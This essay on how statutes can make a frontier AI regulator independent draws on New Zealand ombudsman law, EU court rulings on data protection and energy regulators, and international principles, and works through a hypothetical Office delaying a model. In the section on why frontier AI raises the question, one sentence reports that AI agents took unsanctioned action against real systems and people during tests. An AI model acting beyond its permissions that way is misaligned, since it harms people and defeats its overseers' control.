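# Structural independence for an AI oversight body: staff immunity, rules against outside direction, and control of its own jurisdiction

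## What is an oversight body, and from whom should it be independent?

An oversight body is a public body that uses legal powers to test, supervise or investigate others. Bank supervisors, data protection authorities and ombudsmen are long-established examples. Governments have recently begun to set up similar bodies for frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. Structural independence is the part of such a body's independence that legislators can write into its founding statute: who appoints and dismisses its head, who may instruct it, who can sue its staff, who controls its money, and who decides which cases fall within its remit.

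### Evaluators, regulators and ombudsmen

These bodies differ most in what they can do once they have found something wrong.

An evaluator tests models with the consent of the companies that develop them. One example is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), the institute tests the models that companies choose to submit, has no statutory mandate, and cannot compel a company to change a model because of a bad result. It fits the definition of an oversight body only loosely because it has no statutory powers of its own.

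A regulator can give orders. A frontier AI regulator is an oversight body with legal power over the developers of the most capable models. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks), and its supervision is backed by fines. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a body that evaluates AI, but only the AI Office can act on its findings. A regulator can also have influence beyond its legal powers. Schwab and colleagues found that financial supervisors' guidance on AI carries weight even where it creates no legal duty, because the firms are already registered with the supervisor and can expect questions at the next meeting if they ignore it.

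An ombudsman investigates and recommends. Under New Zealand's *Ombudsmen Act 1975*, an ombudsman may examine a government department's administrative decision, either after a complaint or on the ombudsman's own initiative. The ombudsman may require people to hand over relevant information, with exceptions for matters such as national security and Cabinet deliberations. If the ombudsman thinks the decision was unlawful, unreasonable or wrong, the ombudsman reports this to the department and can recommend a remedy. If the department does not take adequate action within a reasonable time, the ombudsman may send the report to the Prime Minister and then report to the House of Representatives, but cannot overturn the decision.

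Recommendations can still work. Chen (2010), in *New Zealand's Ombudsmen Legislation*, describes a case in which the responsible minister revoked a young Samoan's temporary permit. The ombudsman found some statements in the department's report to the minister open to question and persuaded the department to recommend an extension on a trial basis. The minister then cancelled the revocation. Chen also suggests that the ombudsmen's sparing use of their formal powers may show that persuasion works. That is possible, but an ombudsman whom departments found easy to ignore might also use those powers rarely. Persuasion would probably work less well on an AI company, which does not answer to a parliament as a department does. Designers of an AI regulator can learn more from how ombudsman law protects the office than from the powers it confers.

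### Ministers, companies, and the gap between paper and practice

An ombudsman investigates the government, so the main threat to its independence comes from there. The preamble to the Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019), usually called the Venice Principles, lists the forms that attacks on ombudsmen have taken: physical or mental coercion, legal actions that threaten immunity, reprisals, budget cuts and a narrowing of the mandate. Ministerial influence is pressure of this sort from the government of the day, whether by order or by indirect means.

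A body that oversees companies also needs to be independent of those companies. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions steadily shift towards the interests of those it regulates, and it can happen without any minister taking part. Pressure from companies and ministers can also combine, since a company that fails to sway the regulator can lobby the minister. Protection against one may do little against the other. For example, a statute can cut every formal link between a regulator and the cabinet but still leave the regulator reliant on the companies for data, expertise and recruits.

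Lawyers and political scientists also distinguish formal independence, which the law grants, from actual independence, which is how far a body decides without pressure from government or industry. Anti-corruption practitioners draw much the same distinction. Transparency International's *Best practices for anti corruption commissions* (2013) describes the standards for their agencies as covering independence "both formal and operational". A body can have either kind without the other. The timid head of a body with a strong statute may still consult the minister before every decision, while a body with no statute may be free for years because nobody powerful has yet had a reason to interfere. Legal form is also an unreliable guide to who holds power. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that the recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey", though the guidance creates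 no enforceable duty. If companies can treat a document with no legal force as a command, a regulator's staff can presumably treat a minister's remark the same way.

### Three protections and their source in ombudsman law

Legislators can give an oversight body three protections against these pressures. A no-direction rule forbids outsiders from instructing the body, and often forbids the body from taking instructions. Good-faith immunity protects staff from legal proceedings over their official acts unless they acted in bad faith. The power to seek a declaratory ruling lets the body ask a court to decide what it may oversee. Such a ruling is binding but does not order anyone to pay or to act.

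New Zealand's ombudsman laws are an early source for much of this. Parliament created the office with the Parliamentary Commissioner (Ombudsman) Act 1962, then consolidated and amended that law in 1975. The current version of the 1975 Act contains the immunity in section 26 and the route to the High Court in section 13, which the official notes trace to the 1962 Act.

To protect ombudsmen from outside direction, the New Zealand Parliament relied mostly on the structure of the office. The Governor-General appoints ombudsmen, who are officers of Parliament, on the recommendation of the House, and may remove one only after an address from the House and only for inability to do the job, bankruptcy, neglect of duty or misconduct. The Prime Minister may refer a matter for investigation, but only with the Chief Ombudsman's consent. The House may make general rules to guide the ombudsmen. This arrangement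 limits ministers' influence while giving Parliament some say over how the ombudsmen work. Drafters of an AI statute would have to decide whether to do the same.

### What the international standards ask for

The Venice Principles expressly forbid authorities to instruct an ombudsman and forbid an ombudsman to follow instructions. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional matters, also calls for immunity that continues after an ombudsman or decision-making member of staff leaves office, removal only on grounds exhaustively listed in law, and a budget that the state does not cut during the year unless it also cuts those of other institutions. The Council of Europe records that the UN General Assembly has endorsed the principles and regards them as the first international set of standards for ombudsmen.

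New Zealand itself falls short of them on one point, the term of office. The Venice Commission prefers a single term of at least seven years, whereas New Zealand's ombudsmen serve for five years and may seek reappointment. An ombudsman who hopes for another term has a reason to avoid offending the people who will decide on it. In 2010, Chen had already proposed a single fixed term to protect the ombudsmen's independence.

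The Paris Principles are older and apply to national human rights institutions. They form the annex to the UN General Assembly's *National institutions for the promotion and protection of human rights* (1994), a resolution adopted in December 1993. They call for a mandate set out in the constitution or legislation, a fixed period of office, and enough money for the institution's own staff and premises, so that it is free of financial control that might affect its independence. Government departments may have representatives on the institution, but only in an advisory role. The institution may freely consider any question within its competence. The Principles do not mention immunity for staff.

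The reference point for anti-corruption agencies is the Jakarta Statement. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, about 50 experts, including more than a dozen current and former agency heads, wrote its 16 principles at a meeting in November 2012. UNODC (2012), the UN's office on drugs and crime, presented the Statement as a safeguard for the agencies' operational independence from interference. Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Jakarta Statement on Principles for Anti-Corruption Agencies* (2015) points out that it is a non-binding resolution, endorsed by an international association of such agencies but only noted by the states parties to the UN's anti-corruption convention. Practice has also lagged. When UNODC launched a later commentary on the Statement, it reported that half of the states in the second cycle of reviews under that convention had received a recommendation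 to make their anti-corruption bodies more independent.

Bank supervision offers the closest parallel to a frontier AI regulator, because the supervisor has power over wealthy private firms and the government cares a good deal about how those firms fare. Core Principle 2 of the Basel standards, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Principle 2* (2024), calls for operational independence, adequate resources, and "budgetary processes that do not undermine autonomy". It also requires that the supervisor have legal protection and be accountable for how it does its work and spends its money. The Bank for International Settlements' *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) calls the principles "de facto minimum standards". Supervisors measure their own systems against them, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also use them, so they carry more weight in practice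 than their legal form would suggest.

International standards support the three protections unevenly. All of these standards include some form of freedom from outside interference. The Venice and Basel texts also protect staff, but the Paris Principles do not. Neither the Venice nor the Paris text provides for a body to ask a court to decide the limits of its jurisdiction, so a legislator who wants to grant that power has to look to statutes such as New Zealand's.

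The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI, according to Schwab and colleagues. They found that it covers AI systems in general and places no duty directed at general-purpose models on the eight jurisdictions in their sample that negotiated or signed it. A country that wants a regulator for the developers of those models will therefore have to settle most of the design in its own legislation.

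### Why frontier AI raises the question now

Developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models. A few companies therefore hold both the models and much of the knowledge of how they behave, and other people mostly learn what those companies choose to disclose. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification that Schwab and colleagues collected, ninety allow or require self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party (some allow both). The stakes became clearer in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The Institute counted nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

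Governments want more from AI than safety. Much domestic policy concerns access to computing power, skills and local industry, and Schwab and colleagues observe that many governments find these concerns more pressing than safety. One minister may therefore be responsible for attracting an AI company's investment while a colleague, or the same minister, is responsible for the body that can delay the company's product. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and thinks that countries without a frontier developer would do better to govern how people deploy AI. If he is right about the fragility, there is a stronger case for putting a regulator's protections in statute before its first contested decision, although a statute cannot create political will.

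Few governments have built such a regulator. The mapping by Schwab and colleagues, dated August 2026, covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. It identifies 144 public bodies and other governance actors with some role in general-purpose AI. Fifty-three are ministries or departments, 33 are regulators of particular sectors, 21 are advisory bodies and 15 are data protection authorities. Only nine are dedicated AI regulators, a broad category that includes testing institutes, and five of the nine have no enforcement powers. Nearly four in five of the 144 existed before they had any role in AI.

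Ministries thus make up more than a third of the total, and a ministry that does the overseeing cannot be independent of ministers. Schwab and colleagues chose the sample deliberately, so it is not representative of the world, and it leaves out the United States and China. They recorded each body's formal powers but did not measure its staff, budget or technical ability. Counting enforcement powers also does not show who can put pressure on the people who hold them.

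### An imagined Office

Suppose a parliament creates an Office by statute and gives it the power to test frontier models before release and to order delays. A developer submits a new model six weeks before its planned launch. The Office's testers conclude that the model could help an unskilled attacker break into a power grid's control systems, and the head of the Office orders a three-month delay.

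The developer objects that the model is only an update of one already on the market, so the statute doesn't cover it. Its lawyers write to the lead tester to warn of a personal claim for the lost revenue. The minister for industry, who spent the spring negotiating with the same company over a new data centre, also objects and phones the head of the Office to ask that the delay end within a fortnight. Either of them may have a point, since the tests could be wrong, the statute could be unclear about updates, and the minister answers to voters in a way that the head of the Office does not.

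## What does a rule against outside direction forbid?

The minister phoned the head of the imagined Office and asked for the delay to end within a fortnight. Whether that call broke the law depends on how parliament worded the rule against outside direction. The drafters had to decide whose instructions the rule covers, whether the Office must refuse them, whether the rule applies to general policy as well as single cases, and what happens after a breach. Existing laws differ on all four points, and shorter rules leave more to the courts.

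### How existing laws word the ban

The best-known version is Article 52 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. CNPD's *CHAPTER VI*, a page from Luxembourg's data protection authority, reproduces the text. Each national authority must act with complete independence. Its members must remain free from direct or indirect external influence and must "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody". The Council of Europe's updated data protection convention uses almost the same wording, with "accept" in place of "take".

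"Anybody" covers companies and members of parliament as well as ministers. The duty in that sentence falls on the authority's members, so a member who obeys a minister's instruction breaches it, but the minister who sent the instruction does not. The head of an authority can therefore tell a minister that the law does not allow the head to comply, though this does not stop the minister from trying again. The ban on *seeking* instructions is for a timid head who would otherwise ask the minister's opinion before every decision.

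Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bars the European Central Bank and the national central banks from seeking or taking instructions. It also commits governments and EU institutions not to try to influence the banks' decision-makers. The Venice Principles similarly bind both ombudsmen and the authorities that might instruct them.

The UK kept the GDPR's ban on instructions after leaving the EU. The UK wording of the ban, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 52 GDPR Independence*, is nearly identical except that the duty falls on a single Commissioner. The UK version omits the article's last three paragraphs, which cover resources, staff and budget in the EU version. A drafter who copies only the ban has to cover those matters elsewhere.

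EU energy law has a narrower rule. Under the electricity and gas directives of 2009, a national energy regulator's staff and managers may not ask for or accept "direct instructions" about their regulatory work from a government, a company or anyone else. The word "direct" seems to allow hints and pressure, although the directives also require that regulators be able to decide independently of any political body. Governments may still issue "general policy guidelines", an exception that later became important in court.

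### New Zealand's variant

New Zealand's Ombudsmen Act 1975 instead specifies who may guide an ombudsman and in what form. Under section 15, the House of Representatives may make general rules to guide the ombudsmen, and may change or revoke them. The rules are secondary legislation, so publication requirements apply, although a rule can take effect before it is published. Ombudsmen decide how to run an investigation, within the limits of the Act and those rules.

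Section 15 gives this power to the House, not to any minister. The difference is limited in a parliamentary system, because a government with a majority can usually get a rule through the House. But the government has to do so openly and in general terms, so the power is poorly suited to protecting one department from one investigation.

A committee of the House can give directions on an individual case. If it is considering a petition, it may refer the matter to an ombudsman, who must investigate subject to any "special directions" from the committee. The matter must still fall within the ombudsman's jurisdiction, and the ombudsman makes whatever report he or she thinks fit.

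The Prime Minister has less power than a committee. Under section 13(5), the Prime Minister may refer any matter for investigation except one concerning a judicial proceeding, but only if the Chief Ombudsman consents. After consenting, the ombudsman must investigate at once, whatever else the Act provides, and report to the Prime Minister. The ombudsman may then also report to Parliament. Without the consent requirement, a prime minister could delay investigations the government disliked by filling the office's time with referrals.

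Other provisions give ministers a role in individual cases. After investigating a department, and before forming a final opinion, an ombudsman must consult any minister who asks. This gives the minister only a hearing, but the rule on witnesses gives the government more control. An ombudsman may examine officials and complainants on oath, but needs the Attorney-General's approval in each case to examine anyone else on oath. New Zealand's Attorney-General is a member of the government. Under a similar clause in an AI statute, a minister could, without instructing the regulator, decide whether its investigators may question a company's engineers on oath.

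### Germany's data protection authorities

When a law guarantees independence only briefly, judges have to decide what the guarantee forbids. The leading EU ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2010) in case C-518/07, concerned a 1995 directive that the GDPR has since replaced. The directive required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence" but did not say whether anyone could give them instructions.

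Germany had two kinds of data protection authority. Commissioners who answered only to their parliaments supervised how public bodies handled personal data, and those bodies could not normally instruct them. Separate authorities supervised private companies, and the law of every German state put these authorities under government scrutiny. In principle, a state government could influence their decisions or even cancel a decision and substitute its own. The European Commission objected in 2005 and sued Germany in 2007.

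Germany argued that the authorities needed independence only from the companies they supervised. In its view, government scrutiny was the administration's way of checking its own work, so it did not count as outside influence. Germany added that the officials who did the checking had to pursue the directive's aims, just as the authorities did.

The Court disagreed. It reasoned that a public body is independent in the ordinary sense when it can act freely, without instructions or pressure, and that the word "complete" extends this to freedom from any outside influence, direct or indirect. The judges also looked at the parallel law for the EU's own data protection supervisor, which did forbid seeking or taking instructions. Because both laws rested on the same concept of independence, the judges read the ban into the directive too.

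The Court accepted that the state governments might only want the authorities to follow the law, but it also listed reasons why a government might prefer lax enforcement. The government might be a company's project partner or customer, want access to company databases for tax collection or policing, or favour companies that mattered to the local economy. The officials who scrutinised the authorities worked for that same government, so they might not be objective. The minister in the imagined case, who wants both a data centre and a shorter delay, has a similar conflict.

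The Court held that the mere risk of political influence made the arrangement unlawful, for two reasons. An authority that sees how its overseers tend to decide may adjust its own decisions in advance, which the Court called "prior compliance", and people had to be able to see the authority as impartial. The Court cited no case in which a German authority had given way, so the ruling is not evidence that prior compliance was common. But it shows why counting instructions is a poor test of independence, since a regulator that anticipates the minister's wishes will never receive any.

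Germany also argued that its constitution required the administration to follow the instructions of a government that answers to parliament. Because the data protection authorities could intervene against citizens and companies, it said, a responsible minister had to be able to check that they acted lawfully. Germany argued that their power would lack democratic backing if nobody who answered to voters could correct them.

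The Court replied that a democracy can have public authorities outside the ordinary chain of command, so long as they obey the law and courts can review what they do. It agreed that an authority free of all parliamentary influence would be unthinkable. But parliament or the government could still appoint the authority's management, and the legislature could define its powers and require it to report. Germany also argued that its system had worked for almost 30 years and had served as a model abroad, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to keep it.

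The reply is persuasive on accountability. But the Court counted appointment by the government as a legitimate democratic link without asking whether a head's hope of reappointment could also lead to prior compliance.

### When the government writes general rules

In the 2010 case a government could change individual decisions, but in C-718/18, which the Court decided in September 2021, the German government had written only general rules.

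The EU's energy directives reserve certain tasks for national regulators, including fixing or approving the charges for using electricity and gas networks, or the methods for calculating them. Germany's energy statute allowed the federal government to set those methods by regulation. According to White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator* (2021), the regulations even specified index series for valuing assets and benchmarks for interest rates. The regulator, the Federal Network Agency, then applied the methods to individual companies.

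Germany argued that the regulations were laws and not instructions. It said they were general and abstract, and that the chamber representing the German states had to approve them. Within them, it said, the Agency still decided each case in full independence and with broad discretion. It also argued that decisions of principle, such as those needed for the move to renewable energy, belonged to the elected legislature. Giovanni Pitruzzella, the Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on the case, set out this defence in his opinion.

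Pitruzzella thought that detailed rules could restrict a regulator as effectively as orders. He relied partly on a 2009 ruling against Belgium, which had let another authority define elements of the tariff calculation such as depreciation and profit margins. The regulator still set the final tariff but had to use that authority's figures. He concluded that the "general policy guidelines" allowed by the directives could deal only with matters outside the regulator's reserved tasks, and that even an act of parliament could not direct how the regulator carried out those tasks.

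The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Germany had broken EU law. According to the Court's summary, regulators must be completely independent to treat companies and public bodies impartially. White & Case point out that, under the ruling, regulators must also be independent of the national legislature.

Germany again objected on democratic grounds, and this time the Court added to its earlier answer. It reasoned that the EU's elected institutions had already legislated in detail on how to set network charges, so the regulator's powers were executive, rested on technical assessment, and left no room for decisions "of a political nature". It also noted that parliament could still have some influence over the regulator. Pitruzzella had likewise stressed that the regulator still had to account to parliament for its actions.

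White & Case call the Court's view "highly problematic". They accept that EU rules are detailed enough in some areas, particularly where energy crosses borders, but argue that elsewhere the ruling gives the Agency wide powers over companies' rights without the backing of a national parliament. They also warn that companies lack adequate legal protection, because Germany's Federal High Court reviews the Agency's discretion only to a limited extent. If parliament may not set the criteria and judges do not examine the results closely, a company has few grounds for challenging a decision.

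There is an argument for accepting that drawback to some degree. In *C-718/18 Commission v. Germany*, Huhta (2021) describes the usual justification for making energy regulators independent, which is that independence protects their work from short-term political pressure and so helps the EU pursue its long-term aims. A minister facing an election, for example, has a reason to want lower network charges this year, even if the networks then go without investment.

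The argument transfers only partly to AI. Testers can measure how often a model helps an attacker break into a control system, but how much of that risk the public should accept in return for the model's benefits is a political judgement. Legislators have settled that question in far less detail than EU law settles network charges. A regulator that makes this judgement alone, under a statute that bars ministers from giving policy guidance, is open to Germany's argument from democracy in a way that the energy regulator was not. Parliament could write the criteria for acceptable risk into the statute, or it could let ministers publish general policy on risk but keep them out of individual cases. The second option is more flexible, but only the first prevents ministers from changing the standard whenever a large investment is at stake.

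### What happens after a breach

Both German cases ended with a declaration that Germany had failed to meet its obligations. Each declaration required the legislature to change the law but did not itself change it. Compliance can take a long time. In April 2011, more than a year after the first judgment, the European Commission was still formally asking Germany to comply, according to a Commission announcement reposted by Dissent (2011) in *European Commission requests Germany to ensure independence of data supervisory authority*.

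The energy ruling had even less immediate effect. White & Case explain that the Court of Justice cannot strike down national regulations, though a country that ignores a judgment risks financial penalties. The Federal High Court had already decided in 2019 that the German regulations would continue to apply until the legislature replaced them, and after the judgment the Network Agency announced that it would keep using them until then. So a regulator may have to work for some time under rules that a court has found incompatible with its independence.

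These cases concerned permanent arrangements set out in published law. A minister's private phone call is harder to deal with, because a court can hardly review a call it does not know about, and Article 52 of the GDPR sets no penalty for a minister who gives an instruction.

Appeals against a regulator's decisions protect against outside pressure only some of the time. The extracts in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-718/18 / Judgment* (2021) include a requirement that anyone affected by an energy regulator's decision can challenge it before a body independent of the government. A company would probably appeal if a minister pressed the regulator to treat it harshly. But if a minister pressed the imagined Office to release a model early, the developer would get what it wanted and have no reason to appeal. The people who might suffer from the release would be unlikely to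 know about the pressure, and might have no right to sue if they did.

An AI statute therefore needs to specify its own consequences. It could require the head of the Office to record and publish any contact with a minister about a pending case. It could also allow a court to set aside a decision that the Office made on instruction, and give someone other than the developer the right to ask for this. Publication is probably more useful, since a court challenge depends on somebody finding out about the instruction.

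### Channels that stay open to ministers

Even a strict ban leaves a government with lawful ways to express its wishes, and the UK makes particular use of them. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a minister may issue a statement of strategic priorities for online safety, which the communications regulator, Ofcom, must take into account. The minister may also direct Ofcom to change a draft code of practice on certain grounds, such as national security. Many UK regulators also have a growth duty, which requires them to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth when they use their powers.

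A duty to "have regard" to something is weaker than a duty to follow it. The regulator must consider it properly and should be able to show that it did, but may still decide against it. A rule against outside direction therefore allows a statement of priorities, as long as the statement stays general. A power to direct changes to a code conflicts with the rule unless the statute makes an exception, because the regulator has to comply.

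Some statutes require a minister's approval before a regulator's code can take effect. Although the minister can only approve or reject the code, the regulator has good reason to draft one the minister will approve. This is the "prior compliance" that worried the Court of Justice in 2010. Control over a general code can also decide an individual case. If a code for AI developers sets the score at which a model counts as dangerous, and only one pending model is near that score, whoever controls the code decides that model's case.

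The UK's AI policy shows how these channels can work together. Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach* (2025) describes the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the government. The government endorsed its 50 recommendations. Clifford proposed that departments include "a focus on enabling safe AI innovation" in their strategic guidance to regulators. He also proposed that regulators publish each year how they had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth in their sectors, with measures that could include how long they took to issue guidance or decide on licences.

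Neither proposal includes instructions on how to decide a case, but a regulator that has to publish its licensing times has a reason to decide quickly. A table of delays will not show which of them prevented an accident. The strength of this pressure depends largely on whether regulators also report the harms they averted, which are far harder to count.

Clifford also suggested that if regulators still did too little to promote innovation, the government might create a central body with "higher risk tolerance" and statutory power to license trials of AI products. Those licences would override the rules of individual sectors. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, saw a tension between this and regulators' protective role. He thought a regulator that put people's rights ahead of innovation on the scale the government wanted could be "sidelined and overridden". Clifford presented the central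 body as a possible later step, to be explored first in small pilots. But the prospect of losing a decision to such a body may influence regulators even before it exists.

### Five messages to the Office

Suppose the imagined Office's statute contains the GDPR's ban on instructions and outside influence. It also lets the minister publish general priorities, which the Office must consider but need not follow. During the three-month delay, the minister could send any of the following messages.

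| Message | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A published statement asks the Office to consider jobs in all its decisions. | Allowed | It is public and general, and the Office decides how much weight to give it. |
| A letter passes on evidence that grid operators have fixed the weakness that the testers found. | Allowed | It supplies facts that the testers can check. |
| A new statement of priorities asks the Office to treat updates of existing models as low-risk. | Doubtful | It is general in form but would largely settle the pending case. |
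| The minister phones to ask whether the delay could end within a fortnight. | Doubtful | It is a request and not an order, but it is private and concerns one case. |
| The minister writes: "Approve this model." | Forbidden | It is an instruction about a single decision. |

The letter about the grid is lawful because of its content. The head of the Office should treat it like evidence from anyone else, by putting it on the file and letting the testers check whether the repair works. If the letter also mentioned how much the government valued the developer's investment, it would begin to look like pressure.

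The new statement of priorities resembles the German energy regulations. It names no company, and the minister might sincerely believe that the Office wastes its time on minor updates. But the developer's main argument is that its model is only an update, so the statement would help its current submission. A statute can avoid this problem by applying new priorities only to models that developers submit after publication. The minister could then change the policy, but not for this developer's current model.

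Whether the phone call is forbidden depends mostly on how the statute is worded. If it banned only "direct instructions", as the energy directives do, the minister's lawyers could argue that a question is not an instruction. The GDPR's wording also covers indirect influence, and a court that followed the 2010 judgment would probably find the call forbidden, since the minister has a personal stake in the data centre and no apparent evidence to offer about the model's safety. Without waiting for a court, the head of the Office can reply that the law prevents any discussion of a pending case, and make a note of the conversation.

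If the minister writes "Approve this model" and the head obeys, the head breaches any of the bans on instructions described here. The minister also breaks the law by writing it, but only if parliament bound ministers as well as the Office. The setting of a message matters more than its wording. Even "consider jobs" would become doubtful if the minister said it privately, about this one model, during the delay.

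## How can a government steer a body it may not instruct?

After the head of the imagined Office refuses to discuss the pending model, the minister may still decide who runs the Office next year, how many testers it can afford, whose building it works in, which lawyers advise it, and whether it should exist at all. None of these decisions is an instruction, and a government can usually give a respectable reason for each. Legislators have found safeguards against most of them, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court removed the most important one in the United States in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

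### Appointment and the hope of reappointment

A minister who picks the head of a regulator can choose someone who agrees with the government and will never need an instruction. The usual safeguard is to give someone else a part in the choice. Section 3 of New Zealand's 1975 Act gives one to the House of Representatives. A government with a majority can still push its candidate through the House, but it has to do so in front of the opposition.

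If an ombudsman's post falls vacant while New Zealand's Parliament is not sitting, the government may fill it, but the appointment lapses unless the House confirms it within two months of the start of the next session. Appointing temporary ombudsmen could also change the office's outlook, so the Governor-General may appoint one only if the Chief Ombudsman certifies the need. Even so, a temporary ombudsman who covers for a sick or absent colleague serves at the Governor-General's pleasure and so has much weaker protection than a permanent one. An AI statute needs similar rules, because without them a government could leave the top post empty and let an acting head who hopes for the permanent job run the regulator for years.

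Short renewable terms create the same hope. When a New Zealand ombudsman's five-year term ends, he or she stays in office until a successor takes over, so the government cannot leave the office empty by failing to find a candidate. But an ombudsman who stays on after the term ends can lose the post whenever the House recommends a replacement, and so has a constant reason for caution rather than one that arises every five years.

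A single long term removes that incentive, but it also means losing good heads and keeping mediocre ones. A board adds further protection because its members' terms can end at different times. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026), the seven governors of the US central bank serve staggered 14-year terms. If nobody leaves early, one seat opens every two years, and a president fills only two in a four-year term. Fourteen years is probably too long for an AI regulator, whose members' technical knowledge would quickly become outdated, but staggering also works with terms of seven or eight years.

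### Dismissal, and resignation under pressure

The standard protection against dismissal is for-cause removal, which allows an office-holder to be removed only on grounds listed in law. Section 6 of the New Zealand Act requires both a listed ground and a vote of the House, and disagreement with the government is not a listed ground. Between sessions of Parliament, the government may suspend an ombudsman on the same grounds, but the suspension ends two months into the next session. A court might hesitate to review the reasons for a vote of the House, so the list may restrain what members can say in the debate more than how they vote.

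A government could also try to make an unwelcome head leave by cutting their pay. Section 9 rules this out for ombudsmen. An independent authority sets the salary, which comes out of public money without an annual vote, and nobody may reduce it while the ombudsman is in office. Under the Act, an ombudsman needs the Prime Minister's approval to take any other paid work, so the Prime Minister still has one small favour to grant. The rule sensibly guards against conflicts of interest, but a committee of the House could apply it just as well.

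These protections do little for a head who agrees to leave. In January 2025 Marcus Bokkerink, chair of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, stepped down under pressure from ministers. The government replaced him with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, as interim chair. The government's reason was economic growth. It had recently asked regulators for ideas to promote it, and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said Bokkerink had made way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction.

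Competition campaigners objected to the choice of a former Amazon executive, particularly because the authority was starting to use new powers over the largest digital companies. In the government's defence, voters had elected it on a promise of growth, and the authority's chair does not personally decide merger cases. But the staff who prepare those cases could see which kind of decision had become unwelcome. Although a statute cannot stop a head from resigning, it can require the minister to publish the reasons for any early departure and let a parliamentary committee question both the minister and the departing head before a successor takes over.

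### Money, staff and a place to work

Even if the head's post and salary are secure, the body may still lack the money to employ testers. Under section 31 of the New Zealand Act, Parliament appropriates money specifically for the ombudsmen's running costs, and under section 31A the House chooses their auditor. Their funding therefore does not depend on what a ministry can spare, although a government with a majority still has most of the say over what Parliament appropriates. The Venice Principles also protect against mid-year cuts. A multi-year budget would protect an AI regulator better. Testing the most capable models requires expensive computing time and specialists whom developers also want to hire, so a cut that looks like ordinary thrift could end a whole line of testing.

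A government can control a body less visibly through staff who belong to a ministry. The Chief Ombudsman appoints the office's staff and has an employer's powers over them, and they do not join the public service, so no minister can reward or punish them through their careers.

Austria had not taken that precaution with its data protection commission. By law, the commission's members were not bound by instructions, a rule similar to the one now in the GDPR. But the member who ran its daily business was a federal official whose work a superior could supervise and assess. The commission's office was part of the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department, and Chancellery officials staffed it. The Chancellor also had a right to information about every aspect of the commission's work at any time.

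In October 2012, in *Commission v Austria* (C-614/10), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that all three arrangements broke EU law. The Court accepted that freedom from instructions was essential but held that it was not enough. An official who expects a superior's appraisal may decide cases with it in mind, and the Court again treated this as a risk of "prior compliance". The Chancellery was also one of the bodies the commission had to supervise, so the Chancellery officials who worked for the commission were in effect helping to check their own employer.

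The Court did not require the authority to have a separate budget. A state could fund it through a ministry, provided that the supply of staff and equipment did not compromise the authority's independence. For an AI regulator, borrowing staff from a ministry would be riskier than renting rooms from it, because a tester on loan from the industry ministry expects to return there, perhaps to work for the minister whose data centre depends on the case. The regulator will be strongly tempted to borrow in its first years, when it needs specialists at once and a ministry's technology unit has some. The statute could let the regulator hire its own staff from the first day and bar anyone on loan from working on cases in which the lending ministry has an interest.

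The Chancellor's right to information is a separate risk, because a minister who may ask at any moment how a test is going can put pressure on the body without saying which result would be welcome. New Zealand's ombudsmen report to the House every year, which lets politicians judge their work without following each case as it happens.

### Who decides what the law means

If a regulator relies on government lawyers, they may end up deciding the outcome of its disputes. They can advise that the statute does not cover a case, or decline to appeal when the regulator loses. The imagined Office is vulnerable to this because the developer argues that the statute does not cover an update of an existing model.

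President Trump's Executive Order 14215, issued in February 2025, puts this kind of control in writing. Only the President and the Attorney General may issue authoritative interpretations of the law for the executive branch, and no employee may present a different interpretation as the position of the United States without their authorisation. The order covers agencies that Congress designed to be independent. If the Office were a federal agency, the Attorney General could decide that updates fall outside the statute, and the Office's own lawyers would have to argue that position, even though nobody had told the head to approve this model.

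The order also requires independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the White House for review. The President's budget director sets performance standards for the agencies' heads and may adjust how the agencies spend their money to fit the President's priorities. The order exempts the central bank's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

One argument for having a single interpreter is that a company cannot comply with two agencies that read the same statute in opposite ways. But the courts can choose between the readings, and they have no interest in protecting a data centre. A regulator can at least put its reading before a judge if it employs its own lawyers and may sue and appeal in its own name.

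New Zealand's Attorney-General has a narrower power over evidence. An ombudsman may not demand an answer or document once the Attorney-General certifies that it falls under one of the Act's exceptions, such as the one for national security. In an AI statute, the same clause would let a member of the government block the oversight body from demanding evidence about any model that the armed forces also use. Requiring the Attorney-General to justify each certificate to a judge would make the power harder to misuse.

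### Abolition and merger

A government that cannot dismiss the head of an oversight body may still be able to abolish the post. Hungary's data protection commissioner, András Jóri, began a six-year term in September 2008. At the start of 2012, almost three years before his term was due to end, Hungary replaced his office with a new authority under a different head.

In *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12), decided in April 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a state may redesign its data protection authority, but held that this did not justify ending the term of the commissioner, András Jóri, early. If a government could use a redesign to remove a commissioner, every commissioner would work under that threat, which the Court thought could lead them to comply with the government's wishes in advance. Hungary could have used transitional rules to let Jóri serve out his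 term. The judgment came more than two years after he lost the post and about five months before his term would have ended, so it mainly benefited later commissioners.

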